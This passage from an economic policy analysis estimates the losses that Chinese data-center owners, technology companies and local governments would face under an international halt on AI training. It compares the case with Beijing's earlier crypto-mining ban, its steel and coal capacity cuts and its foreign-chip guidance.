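Net income is rent minus the costs of earning it, mainly electricity and staff. Present value is what future money is worth today. At a discount rate of 8 percent a year, 100 yuan received in one year is worth about 93 yuan today, and 100 yuan received in four years is worth about 74. The second term has to include the best use still open to the owner, such as renting the chips for inference, selling them or closing the center. Leaving this out overstates the loss, and owners seeking compensation have an incentive to do so.

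An owner cannot recover sunk costs, such as the price of a finished hall, but can still decide not to pay avoidable ones, such as next year's electricity or an unsigned chip order. Neither term of the formula includes sunk costs. Suppose a center cost 300 million yuan to build, and a halt cut the value of its future net income from 100 million to 70 million. The halt cost the owner 30 million. Another 200 million was already lost, because the center was never going to earn back its cost. The formula also leaves out loan repayments, since the owner owes them with or without a halt, but they may determine whether a loss bankrupts the owner.

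### A small center that already loses money

As an illustration, take a center with 1,000 chips and running costs of 30 million yuan a year, much like the half-empty western one in Science and Technology Daily. Suppose customers rent its chips for 30 percent of the year at 7 yuan per chip-hour:

1,000 chips × 8,760 hours × 0.30 × 7 yuan = 18.4 million yuan

The center loses 11.6 million yuan a year even without a halt. If chips released from training push the rent down to 5 yuan, revenue falls by 5.3 million yuan. This is a loss from the halt only if the local government would have kept the center open. If the lower rent instead led officials to close it, and closing saved the full 30 million yuan, the government would be 11.6 million yuan a year better off than before the halt.

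Seven yuan is close to the going rate for an A100, an older Nvidia chip. Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), a price-reporting company, put the average around Shanghai at 6.77 yuan per chip-hour in *A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9* (2026). The newer H200 was on offer in the northwest at 22.92 yuan. Many local centers have neither chip. SMM's *Indices trade flat across the board* lists servers with Huawei's 910B chips for rent at 12,000 to 19,000 yuan a month, or about 2 to 3.3 yuan per chip-hour if each server holds eight chips. Most of these are asking prices, and SMM's chief computing analyst calls actual transaction prices opaque in Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026).

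Two price drops in November 2026 suggest that the assumed fall from 7 yuan to 5, or 29 percent, is plausible for a seller that loses a very large tenant but may be too steep for a whole market. After the United States tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, the rent of Nvidia's B300 fell 7 percent in less than a month, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. SpaceX cut its quotes for short-term rentals by 20 to 35 percent while it was unclear whether Anthropic would renew a contract for about 50,000 chips, according to IT之家's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力*.

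The table varies the assumptions for the same 1,000 chips.

| Case | Rent (yuan per chip-hour) | Share of hours rented | Yearly revenue (million yuan) | Lost revenue (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 7 → 5 | 30% | 18.4 → 13.1 | 5.3 |
| Huawei 910B chips | 3 → 2.1 | 30% | 7.9 → 5.5 | 2.4 |
| Some customers also leave | 7 → 5 | 30% → 20% | 18.4 → 8.8 | 9.6 |
| Busy center | 7 → 5 | 60% | 36.8 → 26.3 | 10.5 |

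The busy center loses the most. If its running costs are 30 million yuan, its surplus of 6.8 million becomes a deficit of 3.7 million, so a halt could turn a sound business into one that needs support. A center with those costs breaks even when customers rent 49 percent of its hours at 7 yuan, or 68 percent at 5 yuan. *Chine. Des centres de données vides* (Ferrario 2026), an essay critical of Chinese investment policy, reports that operators put the break-even point at 40 percent or more.

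### A large cluster with customers to lose

A second illustration takes a cluster of 10,000 chips that customers rent for 70 percent of the year at 7 yuan. If half of that work was training and a halt ends it, utilization falls to 35 percent:

10,000 chips × 8,760 hours × 0.35 × 7 yuan = 215 million yuan a year

The owner would save about 15 million yuan on electricity by switching off the unused third or so of the cluster, assuming each unused chip would have drawn 1.25 kilowatts, including its share of the server, and power costs 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour. The rest of the loss depends on what the owner does with the chips and what happens to rents.

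| After the halt | Share of hours rented | Rent (yuan) | Yearly revenue (million yuan) | Lost revenue (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training customers leave | 35% | 7 | 215 | 215 |
| Rents also fall | 35% | 5 | 153 | 276 |
| Inference replaces half the lost hours | 52.5% | 5 | 230 | 199 |
| Inference replaces all the lost hours | 70% | 5 | 307 | 123 |

Even if the owner refills the whole cluster, more than half of the original loss remains, because every customer now pays less. The type of chip matters as much as the number of customers. Losing the training customers would cost about 440 million yuan a year if the cluster used H100s rented at about 14.3 yuan per chip-hour, and about 92 million if it used 910Bs at 3 yuan. A starting utilization of 70 percent is high for a cluster this size. If customers rented 40 percent of the hours before a halt and 20 percent after it, the loss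 at 7 yuan per chip-hour would be 123 million yuan a year.

The stranded value is the sum of the yearly losses over the remaining life of the chips, discounted to the present. Assuming four more years of use and an 8 percent discount rate, a loss of 215 million yuan every year would have a present value of about 710 million. If rents would have fallen 30 percent a year even without the halt, the present value would be 465 million. If the owner also halved the number of unrented hours each year by finding inference customers, it would be 290 million.

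Complete A100 servers sold in bulk for about 1.22 million yuan each in September 2026, according to SMM's *Indexes Edge Up for Two Cards; H200 Rental at 98,000*. At that price, 10,000 chips would be worth about 1.5 billion yuan, so the three estimates equal roughly half, a third and a fifth of the resale value. The highest estimate deserves some weight, because rents for popular Nvidia chips were rising in late 2026. SMM's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* describes a customer who offered 100,000 yuan a month for a three-month rental and could not find a server. Such scarcity gives owners more to lose, but it also makes new customers easier to find.

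### How long owners need to recover their money

Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, says the company can recover its investment in AI computing within three years, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). 郭 gives six to eight years for clusters of 10,000 chips, with a very high risk of losses in the first two or three. Both estimates can be right, because the payback period depends on how much of the time the servers are rented. An H100 server near Shanghai was on sale for 3.21 million yuan, and one in the northwest was on offer for 87,000 yuan a month. At that rate, the rent would cover the purchase price in 3.1 years if the server were rented every month, and in 8.4 years if it were rented 36.8 percent of the time, the national average for card-hours in 2025. Including the building, network, electricity and staff would lengthen both periods.

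The timing of a halt matters most for clusters that recover their cost slowly. Two years after opening, a cluster on course to recover its cost evenly over three years still has a third left to recover, while one that needs seven years has 71 percent left. Not all of the unrecovered cost is a loss from the halt, because clusters could still earn income from inference and some owners would never have recovered their money anyway.

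Lotus Holdings, China's largest producer of the flavor enhancer MSG, shows how an owner can get into trouble even without a halt. According to Ferrario, the company began renting out computing in 2025, reported that its machines were running at nearly 90 percent of capacity, and ordered several thousand more chips that December. Several customers then canceled, and in July 2026 the new chips were still in their packaging. Customers usually rent for one year, while owners need about eight to recover their costs, so owners carry the risk that customers won't renew.

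### A range for the whole country

World Journal reports that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent about $35 billion on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets in 2024 and over $50 billion in 2025, and that SemiAnalysis expected them to spend about $100 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure may be too low. *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？* (丁, 2026) reports that ByteDance was discussing spending up to $70 billion that year. Bloomberg's estimate of $66 billion for leading internet companies, cited in 聯合新聞網's *中美科技巨頭AI投資風格大不同*, can hardly include that sum. Adding the two suggests that the four companies' total could approach $136 billion.

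A halt would strand much less value than this spending total. If equipment loses a fifth of its cost each year, about $142 billion of the $185 billion in the SemiAnalysis series would remain at the end of 2026. Some of that money went on overseas data centers, ordinary servers, warehouses and offices. Training accounts for a quarter or a little more of the AI equipment in China according to Chinese estimates, although worldwide estimates are nearer half. After a halt, owners could reuse much of the training equipment for inference. The table multiplies these shares under three sets of assumptions, which are illustrative and not measured.

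| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value left after depreciation | $142 billion | $142 billion | $142 billion |
| Share in AI computing in China | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Share used for training | 20% | 27% | 50% |
| Value lost after reuse | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Direct loss | $4 billion | $13 billion | $43 billion |

With spending of $136 billion in 2026, the middle figure would rise to about $17 billion. The table leaves out carriers, landlords and local centers, which the four companies' accounts do not cover. A second method counts all owners' chips, starting from the 2,592 EFLOPS of capacity that China had at the end of September 2026. That equals about 2.6 million H100s, which would cost roughly 1.05 trillion yuan at the server price near Shanghai. If a quarter of that capacity did training and lost half its value, the loss would be about 130 billion yuan, or $20 billion. This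 is probably too high, because customers pay less for most Chinese chips, but it suggests that the middle estimate is the right order of magnitude.

Neither method includes the fall in rents on chips that were already running inference. In the middle case those chips are worth about $73 billion, so a lasting 10 percent fall in their value would cost their owners about $7 billion. Their customers, most of whom are also Chinese, would gain about as much from cheaper computing. The loss and the gain would roughly cancel out for China as a whole, and they would also cancel out within a company that runs its own apps on its own chips. Owners who rent chips to others would still lose money, and they would probably be more vocal about it than the customers who gained.

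High equipment prices are another reason to be careful with totals based on spending. ByteDance raised its 2026 budget by at least 25 percent in the spring, partly because memory had become more expensive (Feng, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, 2026). Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expects equipment prices to stay high in 2027 and fall substantially in 2028 (Yicai Global, *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*, 2026). If he is right, chips bought in 2026 will lose a lot of value by 2028 even without a halt.

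### The 4 trillion yuan that is mostly unspent

China's computing networks will receive 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030, mainly from companies, according to a spokesperson for the state planner, the NDRC, in Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). Wallstreetcn's *Insights into China's AI Development from Three Consecutive NDRC Press Conferences* (2026) attributes the estimate to unnamed "relevant institutions". If a halt came early, most of this money would be unspent, though opponents of a halt could easily present the whole sum as a loss. Investors could cancel projects that depended on training and go ahead with those meant for inference.

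The next table assumes that companies spend 800 billion yuan in each of the five years and that the assets lose a fifth of their original value each year. Buildings last longer than five years, so the last column is somewhat low.

| Halt begins at the end of | Already spent (trillion yuan) | Not yet spent (trillion yuan) | Value left in what was bought (trillion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
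| 2027 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 2028 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 2029 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 2030 | 4.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

The value that a halt could affect more than doubles between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. After that the increase slows, because older chips lose value almost as fast as companies buy new ones. The share of computing used for training may also fall to 15 or 20 percent by the end of the decade. If half of the training equipment's value were lost, a halt at the end of 2026, with a training share of 27 percent, would strand about 97 billion yuan of investment. A halt at the end of 2030, with a training share of 15 percent, would strand 150 billion yuan. A later halt would therefore still cause a larger loss, but the loss would grow proportionally less than spending.

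Much of the increase would come soon. Alibaba expects its heaviest investment in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and ByteDance might spend $100 billion on AI in 2027. Companies also commit money before they receive any machines. Tencent's free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and investing in it, was minus 69.1 billion yuan in the September quarter of 2026. It would have been plus 16.9 billion without advance payments for computing, according to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026), so Tencent paid 86 billion yuan in advance in three months. It cannot recover that money if the contracts do not allow refunds.

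Other plans are easier to change. Alibaba said in September that it would expand its data centers worldwide to more than 20 gigawatts by 2032, but in November Wu said it might lower its long-term target because governments were changing their rules on computing. In December, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were still deciding how much of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to move to Chinese chips, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. Everlyn and colleagues found that Chinese developers routinely finish a 100-megawatt data center in under a year. This lets them commit money later than developers in countries where construction is slower.

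### Who would carry the loss

The technology companies would probably lose the most money, because they own most of the valuable chips. They are already spending more cash than they bring in. Alibaba and Tencent invested 131.9 billion yuan in the September quarter and had a combined free cash outflow of 103.6 billion, according to 金融界's *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI* (2026). But a halt would also let them cut spending, because part of that outflow pays for chips to train models that would be forbidden, and rivals abroad would have to stop too. Tencent made an adjusted operating profit of 68.1 billion yuan in the quarter, so it could write off a large cluster without going bankrupt.

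The companies raise money in different ways, so the losses would reach different investors. Alibaba sold $10 billion of new shares in August 2026 to fund AI computing, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*, and its share price had fallen about 40 percent in the year to November. Tencent has preferred bonds. ByteDance, which is unlisted, turned to banks and by September had largely arranged a loan of $29.6 billion, up from the $20 billion it first sought. The loan runs for three years, extendable to five, at an initial 0.68 percentage points above a benchmark American interest rate. That margin is among the lowest for a Chinese technology company, which suggests the banks see little risk. ByteDance can use the money for general purposes and would repay it from company-wide earnings, so idle training chips alone would hardly endanger the loan.

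Because ByteDance rents nearly all its data-center space, its landlords carry much of its risk. It is the most important customer for the Chinese landlords that lease whole halls. If it needed less space after a halt, it could let leases expire or demand lower rents, leaving the landlords with the buildings and the debts on them. Some of those landlords would be foreign. Everlyn and colleagues expect large Chinese technology companies to double their overseas leases between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts.

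Investors in data-center funds face a similar risk. These funds own finished buildings and pay out most of the rent left after costs. If a fund collects 100 million yuan in rent and spends 40 million on costs and interest, a 10 percent fall in rent cuts the amount left to pay out by 17 percent, from 60 million to 50 million. Long leases would delay the fall. The loss would be much smaller for a fund whose tenants run apps than for one whose main tenant trains models.

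The state carriers are better placed than most owners. 郭 reports that in the first half of 2026 China Mobile's revenue from AI computing services grew 130.1 percent and China Telecom's AI computing business grew 95 percent. China Mobile has signed contracts for capacity it has not yet built, so it could lose some expected income. But it could redirect chips to its own services, and no single county depends on its survival.

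Local state companies own fewer valuable chips but are less able to absorb a loss. The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* reports that a November 2026 commentary in Study Times, the newspaper of the Central Party School, warned that centers without customers would struggle to recover their costs, would put sustained pressure on local state capital and might create financial risks. That pressure comes from poor investments, so a halt would add to it but would not be its main cause.

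Many of these companies are financing vehicles whose borrowing counts as "hidden debt", which local governments are expected to repay but do not record as their own. Hidden local debt fell from 14.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2023 to 6.5 trillion at the end of 2025, according to official figures. Most of the drop probably came from Beijing's policy of replacing hidden debt with official local government bonds, which changes the lender and the terms but leaves local governments owing money. The figures do not separate computing centers from roads, housing and other projects, so the banks' exposure to the centers is unknown.

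### A national danger or a local one?

If a halt still allows inference, the losses look too small to threaten China's financial system. If local state companies carried a quarter of the 130-billion-yuan loss estimated from server prices, in line with their market share, they would lose about 33 billion yuan, or half a percent of the remaining hidden debt. Their real share is probably lower, because so many of their chips were already idle. Even the high estimate of $43 billion, about 290 billion yuan, is little more than six months of investment by Alibaba and Tencent.

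A halt that also restricted inference would be much more serious. In the middle case, the four companies' AI equipment in China is worth about $100 billion, and a strict limit on inference could put most of it at risk, along with their landlords' buildings. Stock market losses could also far exceed the value of the stranded machines. Three Chinese chip companies each lost between 17 and 25 percent of their market value in one day in November, after authorities announced an investigation into Shanghai's party secretary. A training halt would directly threaten chipmakers' future orders and force investors to revise their expectations of what future models could earn.

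Canceled construction may hurt the national economy more than stranded chips. Total fixed investment in China fell 6.7 percent in the first seven months of 2026, according to Ferrario, while investment in information transmission, which includes data centers, grew by more than a quarter in the first half. Canceling projects would strand no assets, but it would remove one of the few kinds of investment that were still growing.

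The loss could be severe for some localities. Guizhou, which has many data centers, had the second-worst ratio of debt to revenue among China's 31 provincial-level governments in 2024, according to TechRadar's *China is quietly building a data center empire in its poorest provinces*. If Jiashan county's 5-billion-yuan data center lost only a tenth of its value, the loss would be 500 million yuan. Beijing could easily cover that, but a county government might have to choose between supporting the center's owner and paying for other services.

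## How Beijing has imposed losses on local and corporate investors before

Beijing has ordered local governments and companies to give up working assets before, and the owners seem to have received little in return. From 2016 it closed steel mills and coal mines. In 2021 it banned cryptocurrency mining, which left large numbers of specialized computers without a legal use in China. In late 2025 regulators told some state-funded data centers to remove foreign AI chips.

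### The mining ban of 2021

Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, has no central bank. Instead, computers around the world compete to add the next batch of payments to a shared record by guessing numbers until one meets a set condition, and the owner of the winning machine receives new bitcoins. Each guess is a hash, and a country's share of mining is its share of all the guesses made per second. Miners use machines built for this one task. Electricity is their main running cost, so miners in China set up in the coal regions of Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia and the hydropower regions of Sichuan and Yunnan.

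Inner Mongolia acted before Beijing, shutting its cryptocurrency mines by April 2021 under a notice of 9 March to meet its energy targets (China Daily, *Inner Mongolia shutters cryptocurrency mining operations*, 2021). The national campaign began on 21 May, when Vice Premier Liu He called for a "severe" crackdown. Three days later, mining operators were already leaving the country (Lau, *Crypto miners pull out of China as Beijing intensifies its crypto crackdown*, 2021).

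Other provinces followed within weeks. Qinghai ordered a complete shutdown on 9 June, according to a People's Daily chronology in the Centre for China Analysis and Strategy's *CHINA-ECONOMY*. Xinjiang told power plants in one industrial zone to close the bitcoin mines there by the same day. Miners with a combined 1.9 gigawatts in Xinjiang reportedly stopped, according to The Block's *Chinese bitcoin mining pools see further hash rate plunge* (2021). That is more capacity than Ulanqab's data centers had online in 2025.

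On 18 June 2021, Sichuan gave the state grid two days to cut off 26 cryptocurrency mines, most of them in government-approved industrial parks. A former miner told AFP that working groups came to check that owners had removed their machines (Hong Kong Free Press, 2021). Yunnan acted less directly, targeting mines that bought cheap electricity straight from power stations, which could amount to a ban in practice, according to Fortune (2021).

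The national rules came last, issued by the NDRC and ten other bodies on 3 September and published three weeks later. They prohibited new mines, stopped power companies from supplying miners and withdrew public money. They also made the ban on new mines a criterion for assessing local governments, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). Existing mines had some time to close but paid an electricity surcharge until they did. Sichuan set it at 2 yuan per kilowatt-hour, on top of an ordinary commercial price of less than 1 yuan.

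Investors seem to have received no compensation, and the courts gave them little help. One company sued in Beijing for 5.3 million yuan in lost mining income under a contract it had signed in June 2020, almost a year before the crackdown. The court held that the contract was void because it violated public order, and the Supreme People's Court later published the ruling as a model for other judges. If courts treated training contracts the same way after a halt, a customer could refuse to pay years of promised rent and the data center's owner would have no claim.

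Some local governments had risked their reputations as well as their land by supporting mining. The Block (2021) reported that the government of Fuzhou, Jiangxi, offered land, resources and political support for a giant "data center" without stating that it was for mining. The private partners had already set up a $600 million site there with room for 24,000 machines. The South China Morning Post reported that Xiao Yi, the city's party chief, presented the local mining firm as a model of the digital economy, and that the firm passed itself off as a big-data and cloud business.

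A court sentenced Xiao to life in prison in August 2023. His crimes included illegally helping crypto miners, but he had also taken more than 125 million yuan in bribes, according to Caixin's *Ex-Provincial Official Gets Life for Bribery and Aiding Crypto Mining* (2023). The bribes alone could explain a very heavy sentence, so the case is weak evidence of the risk to an honest official who backs the wrong industry.

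### The covert return

Miners resisted by leaving China or hiding their operations. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs 2021) found that mining worldwide fell 38 percent in June 2021, roughly equal to China's share before the crackdown, then recovered by 20 percent over July and August as some of the Chinese machines started up abroad. Kazakhstan's share rose from 8.2 percent in April to 18.1 percent in August.

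The table's estimates of China's share up to January 2022 come from Cambridge University, two of them via CoinDesk's *China Can’t Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022). The last two estimates come from Hashrate Index, a mining data service, via South China Morning Post's *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (2025) and Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Hash Still Concentrated As Top 3 Nations Control 65%*. The two series may not be strictly comparable.

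| Date | China's share of bitcoin mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| June 2021 | 34.3% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |
| October 2025 | 14% |
| April 2026 | 12% |

The zero is probably wrong. Cambridge locates miners by their internet addresses, which miners can disguise by connecting through a foreign server. According to Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), miners are unlikely to have found or built so many hidden sites in a single month. More likely, many of them kept working through the summer behind foreign addresses and later felt safe enough to use Chinese ones. The June drop is more reliable because it also appears in the worldwide total, which doesn't change when miners disguise their location.

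Mining in China has recovered since the ban, even though the country's share of the worldwide total has fallen. The Cambridge figures imply that Chinese miners made about 41 quintillion guesses per second in June 2021, during the crackdown, and about 40 quintillion in January 2022. In October 2025, China's 14 percent share of a much larger worldwide total came to about 150 quintillion. The number of machines has grown less than that, because newer machines make more guesses with the same electricity, but the ban clearly did not end mining in China. The South China Morning Post attributes the revival partly to cheap electricity and a data-center boom in energy-rich provinces.

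Mining machines had no other use, but their owners could ship them to a country where mining was legal. Under a global halt, training would be illegal in every participating country, but owners of AI chips could use them for inference without moving them. A county center with few customers for its chips might be better off with the miners' option of shipping equipment abroad.

### Steel and coal from 2016

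In early 2016 China had far more steel mills and coal mines than it needed, which was pushing down prices. The government said it would close 100 to 150 million tonnes of annual steel capacity and 500 million tonnes of coal capacity within three to five years. It also stopped approving new coal mines for three years, according to *China to axe 1.8 million coal, steel jobs*, which puts the expected job losses at 1.3 million in coal and 500,000 in steel. The two industries employed about 12 million people, according to Lincoln Daily News, so roughly one in seven workers would lose their jobs.

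Local governments stood to lose tax revenue as well as jobs. An expert told Xinhua Silk Road that they would be very reluctant to make the cuts unless the central authorities intervened. Fortune (2016) reported that by August the NDRC was pressing them to speed up, although some worried about growth.

They then beat the targets for the year. China closed 65 million tonnes of steel capacity against a target of 45 million, and 290 million tonnes of coal capacity against a target of 250 million, according to SteelOrbis' *State Council* (2017). But it relocated only 700,000 workers, fewer than the 880,000 the NDRC had planned for. This suggests that some of the closed plants had few employees left, perhaps because they had already stopped producing. A local government with a closure target to meet would naturally offer idle plants first. Under an agreement that limited computing capacity, provinces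 could likewise give up their empty data centers and keep the busy ones running.

Other steel capacity escaped the cuts because it was missing from the official count. Small mills melted scrap in induction furnaces to make cheap, substandard steel, and Beijing had to run a separate campaign against them in 2017. Steel production also rose again, from about 800 million tonnes in 2016 to more than a billion in 2020. Local evasion explains part of what happened in steel, but in coal the central government reversed its own policy. After power shortages in 2021, it told mines to produce more, and output reached a record of about 4.7 billion tonnes in 2023.

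Of the three cases, only the steel and coal cuts had a large compensation fund, and it was for workers. The central government set aside 100 billion yuan for relocating them, including retraining, according to IEA's *China’s coal and steel capacity cuts and worker re-employment* (2023). It planned to collect another 46 billion yuan through a surcharge on coal-fired power, and local governments would add their own funds. Fortune (2016) pointed out that this money would do little about the debts of failing companies. In 2017 China spent 22.2 billion yuan on 377,000 laid-off workers, according to Reuters' *China spends $3.4 billion to resettle steel, coal workers in 2017* (2018), or about 59,000 yuan each.

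A fund on those terms would hardly help the owners of computing centers. Assuming, for illustration, that each of China's 500 centers had 50 employees and all of them lost their jobs, payments of 59,000 yuan each would total about 1.5 billion yuan. The loss on training chips, estimated from server prices, would be 130 billion yuan. Nearly all the damage from a halt would be to capital, and Beijing gave mill and mine owners much less help with capital losses.

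### Foreign chips in state-funded data centers

The third order concerns AI computing directly. According to Reuters' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025), the government issued guidance requiring new data-center projects with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Regulators required projects less than 30 percent complete to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. They would decide on projects further along case by case.

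The rule is strictest for owners who have spent the least. The owner of a project that is 10 percent complete can change the chip order and redesign the hall for different servers, while an owner close to opening would have to rip out finished work. Negotiators could use a similar threshold for a training halt, so that half-built centers switch to inference and finished ones have longer to adapt.

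The guidance could apply to much of the industry, because most data centers in China have received some state money. Reuters counted more than $100 billion of state funding for AI data-center projects since 2021. Some projects stopped before construction began, including one in a northwestern province where a private company had planned to install Nvidia chips. But the account rests on two unnamed sources, who did not identify the regulators or know whether the guidance applied nationwide.

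A year later, many developers were still planning to use Nvidia chips. For *Jensen Huang exit, US scrutiny imperil US$3 billion in Chinese AI projects* (November 2026), Reuters examined more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and other documents and found projects worth over 23 billion yuan that specified Nvidia chips restricted by American export controls. Local governments backed some of these projects. IDC estimated that Nvidia still supplied 34 percent of the AI accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026.

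Several of the documents are more recent than the guidance. According to Baptista, in *Factbox-China's $3 billion-plus pipeline of Nvidia-powered AI data centres*, a government prospectus in Jilin advertised a 2.26-billion-yuan center in April 2026. The center would combine Nvidia H100s with Chinese chips, and bank loans would cover about 80 percent of the cost. In July a company in Gansu awarded a 1.16-billion-yuan construction contract for a center with about 3,072 Nvidia chips. A subsidiary of a state-owned group led the winning consortium.

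Reuters does not connect these projects with the guidance, though they look like defiance of it. Some may have no state funding, and others may be in provinces where the rule does not apply. Regulators may also have granted exceptions. Even so, an official who publishes a prospectus that includes H100s presumably does not expect to be punished. Beijing's own plans also leave room for foreign equipment. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a draft five-year plan for a national network of AI data centers, costing about $295 billion, would use 80 percent domestic technology.

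No figure is available for the cost of the removals. Owners who took out Nvidia chips could probably sell them, since a rack of B300s that costs about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Replacing them would be harder. The same article puts the year's supply of Chinese-designed AI chips at 3.5 million at most and demand at well over 5 million. An owner who complied might therefore have recovered the price of the chips but had an empty data hall for months.

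### How a training halt compares

| | Mining ban | Steel and coal cuts | Foreign-chip guidance | Training halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic priority | Low; Beijing saw little economic value | Important industries, but with too much capacity | Serves a priority, domestic chips | Restricts a priority |
| State ownership | Mostly private, with some state firms | Many state firms | Any project with state money | Carriers and local state firms own about half the market |
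| Jobs at risk | Probably few | 1.8 million | Few | Few in data centers; more among builders and model developers |
| Purpose | Domestic: energy, emissions and financial risk | Domestic: prices and surplus capacity | Domestic: self-reliance | A foreign agreement, perhaps with a shared safety aim |

Ownership affects how easily Beijing can give orders and how much an order costs it. The party can replace the head of a state company that refuses to comply. In November 2021 the NDRC turned to state-owned enterprises involved in cryptocurrency mining, according to Global Times' *China's top economic planner further regulates virtual currency mining* (2021). But most miners were private, so private owners bore most of the losses. After a training halt, government-owned companies would bear much of the loss, and Beijing might have to rescue some of them.

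A halt would be easier to impose because few jobs are at stake. Idling chips would not set off protests by laid-off workers, as closing mines can, and fear of such unrest was a main reason for the 2016 fund. But with few jobs to protect, the owners would also have a weaker case for public money, so they would probably cite tax revenue, debts and China's position in AI instead.

An international agreement would need much better compliance than any of the three orders achieved. When mining in China recovered to a fifth of the world total, Beijing could ignore it or start another campaign. Under a treaty, the other members could treat the same amount of secret training as a breach and withdraw. Large training runs are harder to hide than mining in one respect, because their chips have to exchange results constantly, while a miner can spread machines across many small sites. But they are easier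 to disguise, because an inspector would have to determine whether a busy data center was training models or running lawful inference, whereas every operating mine in China was illegal.

The precedents are good evidence that Beijing can shut down an industry quickly over local objections. Within a month of a vice premier's statement, Sichuan cut off mines in parks that its own officials had approved. The precedents are much weaker evidence that Beijing can keep an industry shut, since mining and steel production both returned. A halt of a few months looks well within Beijing's power, but one that lasted for years would need continuous inspection and continued support from the central government.

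These cases don't show whether Beijing would want a halt on AI training, because in each of them the order suited its own plans. The ban on cryptocurrency mining saved electricity and removed a financial risk. Closing surplus mills and mines raised prices for the ones that survived, and the guidance on chips gave Huawei and its Chinese rivals more customers. The rules of September 2021 even told officials to distinguish cryptocurrency mining from big data and cloud computing, so Beijing was protecting other data centers while it stranded the ones used for mining.

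The record contains no case of Beijing sacrificing a national priority, which is unsurprising. Ministries with budgets and published targets back a technology with that status, and they would resist an order to give it up before the order reached a province. The NDRC led the campaign against cryptocurrency mining, but for a training halt it would have to act against computing work that it sent west itself through the East Data West Computing program.

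Local governments would also have a better argument than in 2021 that Beijing should share the loss, because Beijing had asked for the centers. The officials in Fuzhou had disguised a cryptocurrency mine as a data center, while those who built AI computing centers were mostly following national plans, even if they built too many. Xi's warnings against blind investment came after much of the money had been spent.

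## How provinces and companies would press their case in Beijing

A county that borrowed to build a computing center has no direct say in whether China signs an international agreement. It would have to complain through a province, a ministry, a state company or a well-placed expert, each with its own interests. There is no public record of anyone in China lobbying over a training halt, which is unsurprising while no agreement is on offer. The likely pattern therefore has to be inferred from how provinces and companies have pressed Beijing on other matters.

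### Bargaining inside the state

Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg gave the classic account of such bargaining in *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study of energy decisions, including the Three Gorges dam. They found that authority below the top leaders was fragmented. A ministry and a province hold equal rank, so neither can give the other binding orders, and a large project advances only when enough ministries and provinces agree. An agency drops its objection in return for money, a site or a change in the design. Disputes they can't settle go to the top leaders, who have little time for them.

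The book describes China in the 1980s. Xi has since moved many decisions from ministries to party commissions that he or close colleagues lead, which makes it harder for a ministry to block a policy, but someone still has to work out the details. If the same pattern held for a halt, a few leaders would decide whether to join, while ministries, provinces and state companies bargained over the list of sites, the exemptions and the money. The MIRI draft treaty would give China 120 days to declare its clusters, and Beijing would need local officials to find the ones in county data halls.

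Provinces don't have equal access to China's top leaders. When the current Politburo, a party body of about two dozen senior officials, took office in 2022, it included the party secretaries of Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin, Chongqing, Guangdong and Xinjiang. The leaders of Inner Mongolia, Gansu, Ningxia and Guizhou, the four remote hubs of the East Data West Computing program, were not members. They normally belong to the much larger Central Committee, but it usually meets only once a year.

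A province without a Politburo seat can still make its case when leaders visit. Inner Mongolia's party secretary and government chairman accompanied Xi to Ulanqab on 16 October 2026, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *习近平考察中国AI算力重镇乌兰察布* (2026). UDN identified Vice Premier He Lifeng and Zheng Shanjie, the head of the NDRC, in the official photographs. Provincial leaders could therefore show their data centers to the people who would probably settle the budget for a halt. Ding Xuexiang, another vice premier and a member of the Politburo's Standing Committee, had toured computing sites in Beijing, Hebei and Inner Mongolia in May, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier calls for accelerating national integrated computing network* (2026). Such visits favor places with impressive sites, because local officials are unlikely to show a vice premier a half-empty data center.

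Ministries would have their own reasons to object. On 26 November 2026 the NDRC, the industry ministry MIIT and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates online content and data, issued a joint plan for communications networks up to 2030. Global Times' *China's 2030 roadmap targets 6G, computing networks* reports that MIIT wants to build this infrastructure moderately ahead of demand. The plan also calls for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, according to *China’s 2030 roadmap puts 6G and computing networks in focus* (2026). A low cap on cluster size would force the three agencies to withdraw a target they had just published. The Cyberspace Administration might object less strongly than the NDRC and MIIT, which promote the industry, because it could gain new powers by helping to enforce the limits.

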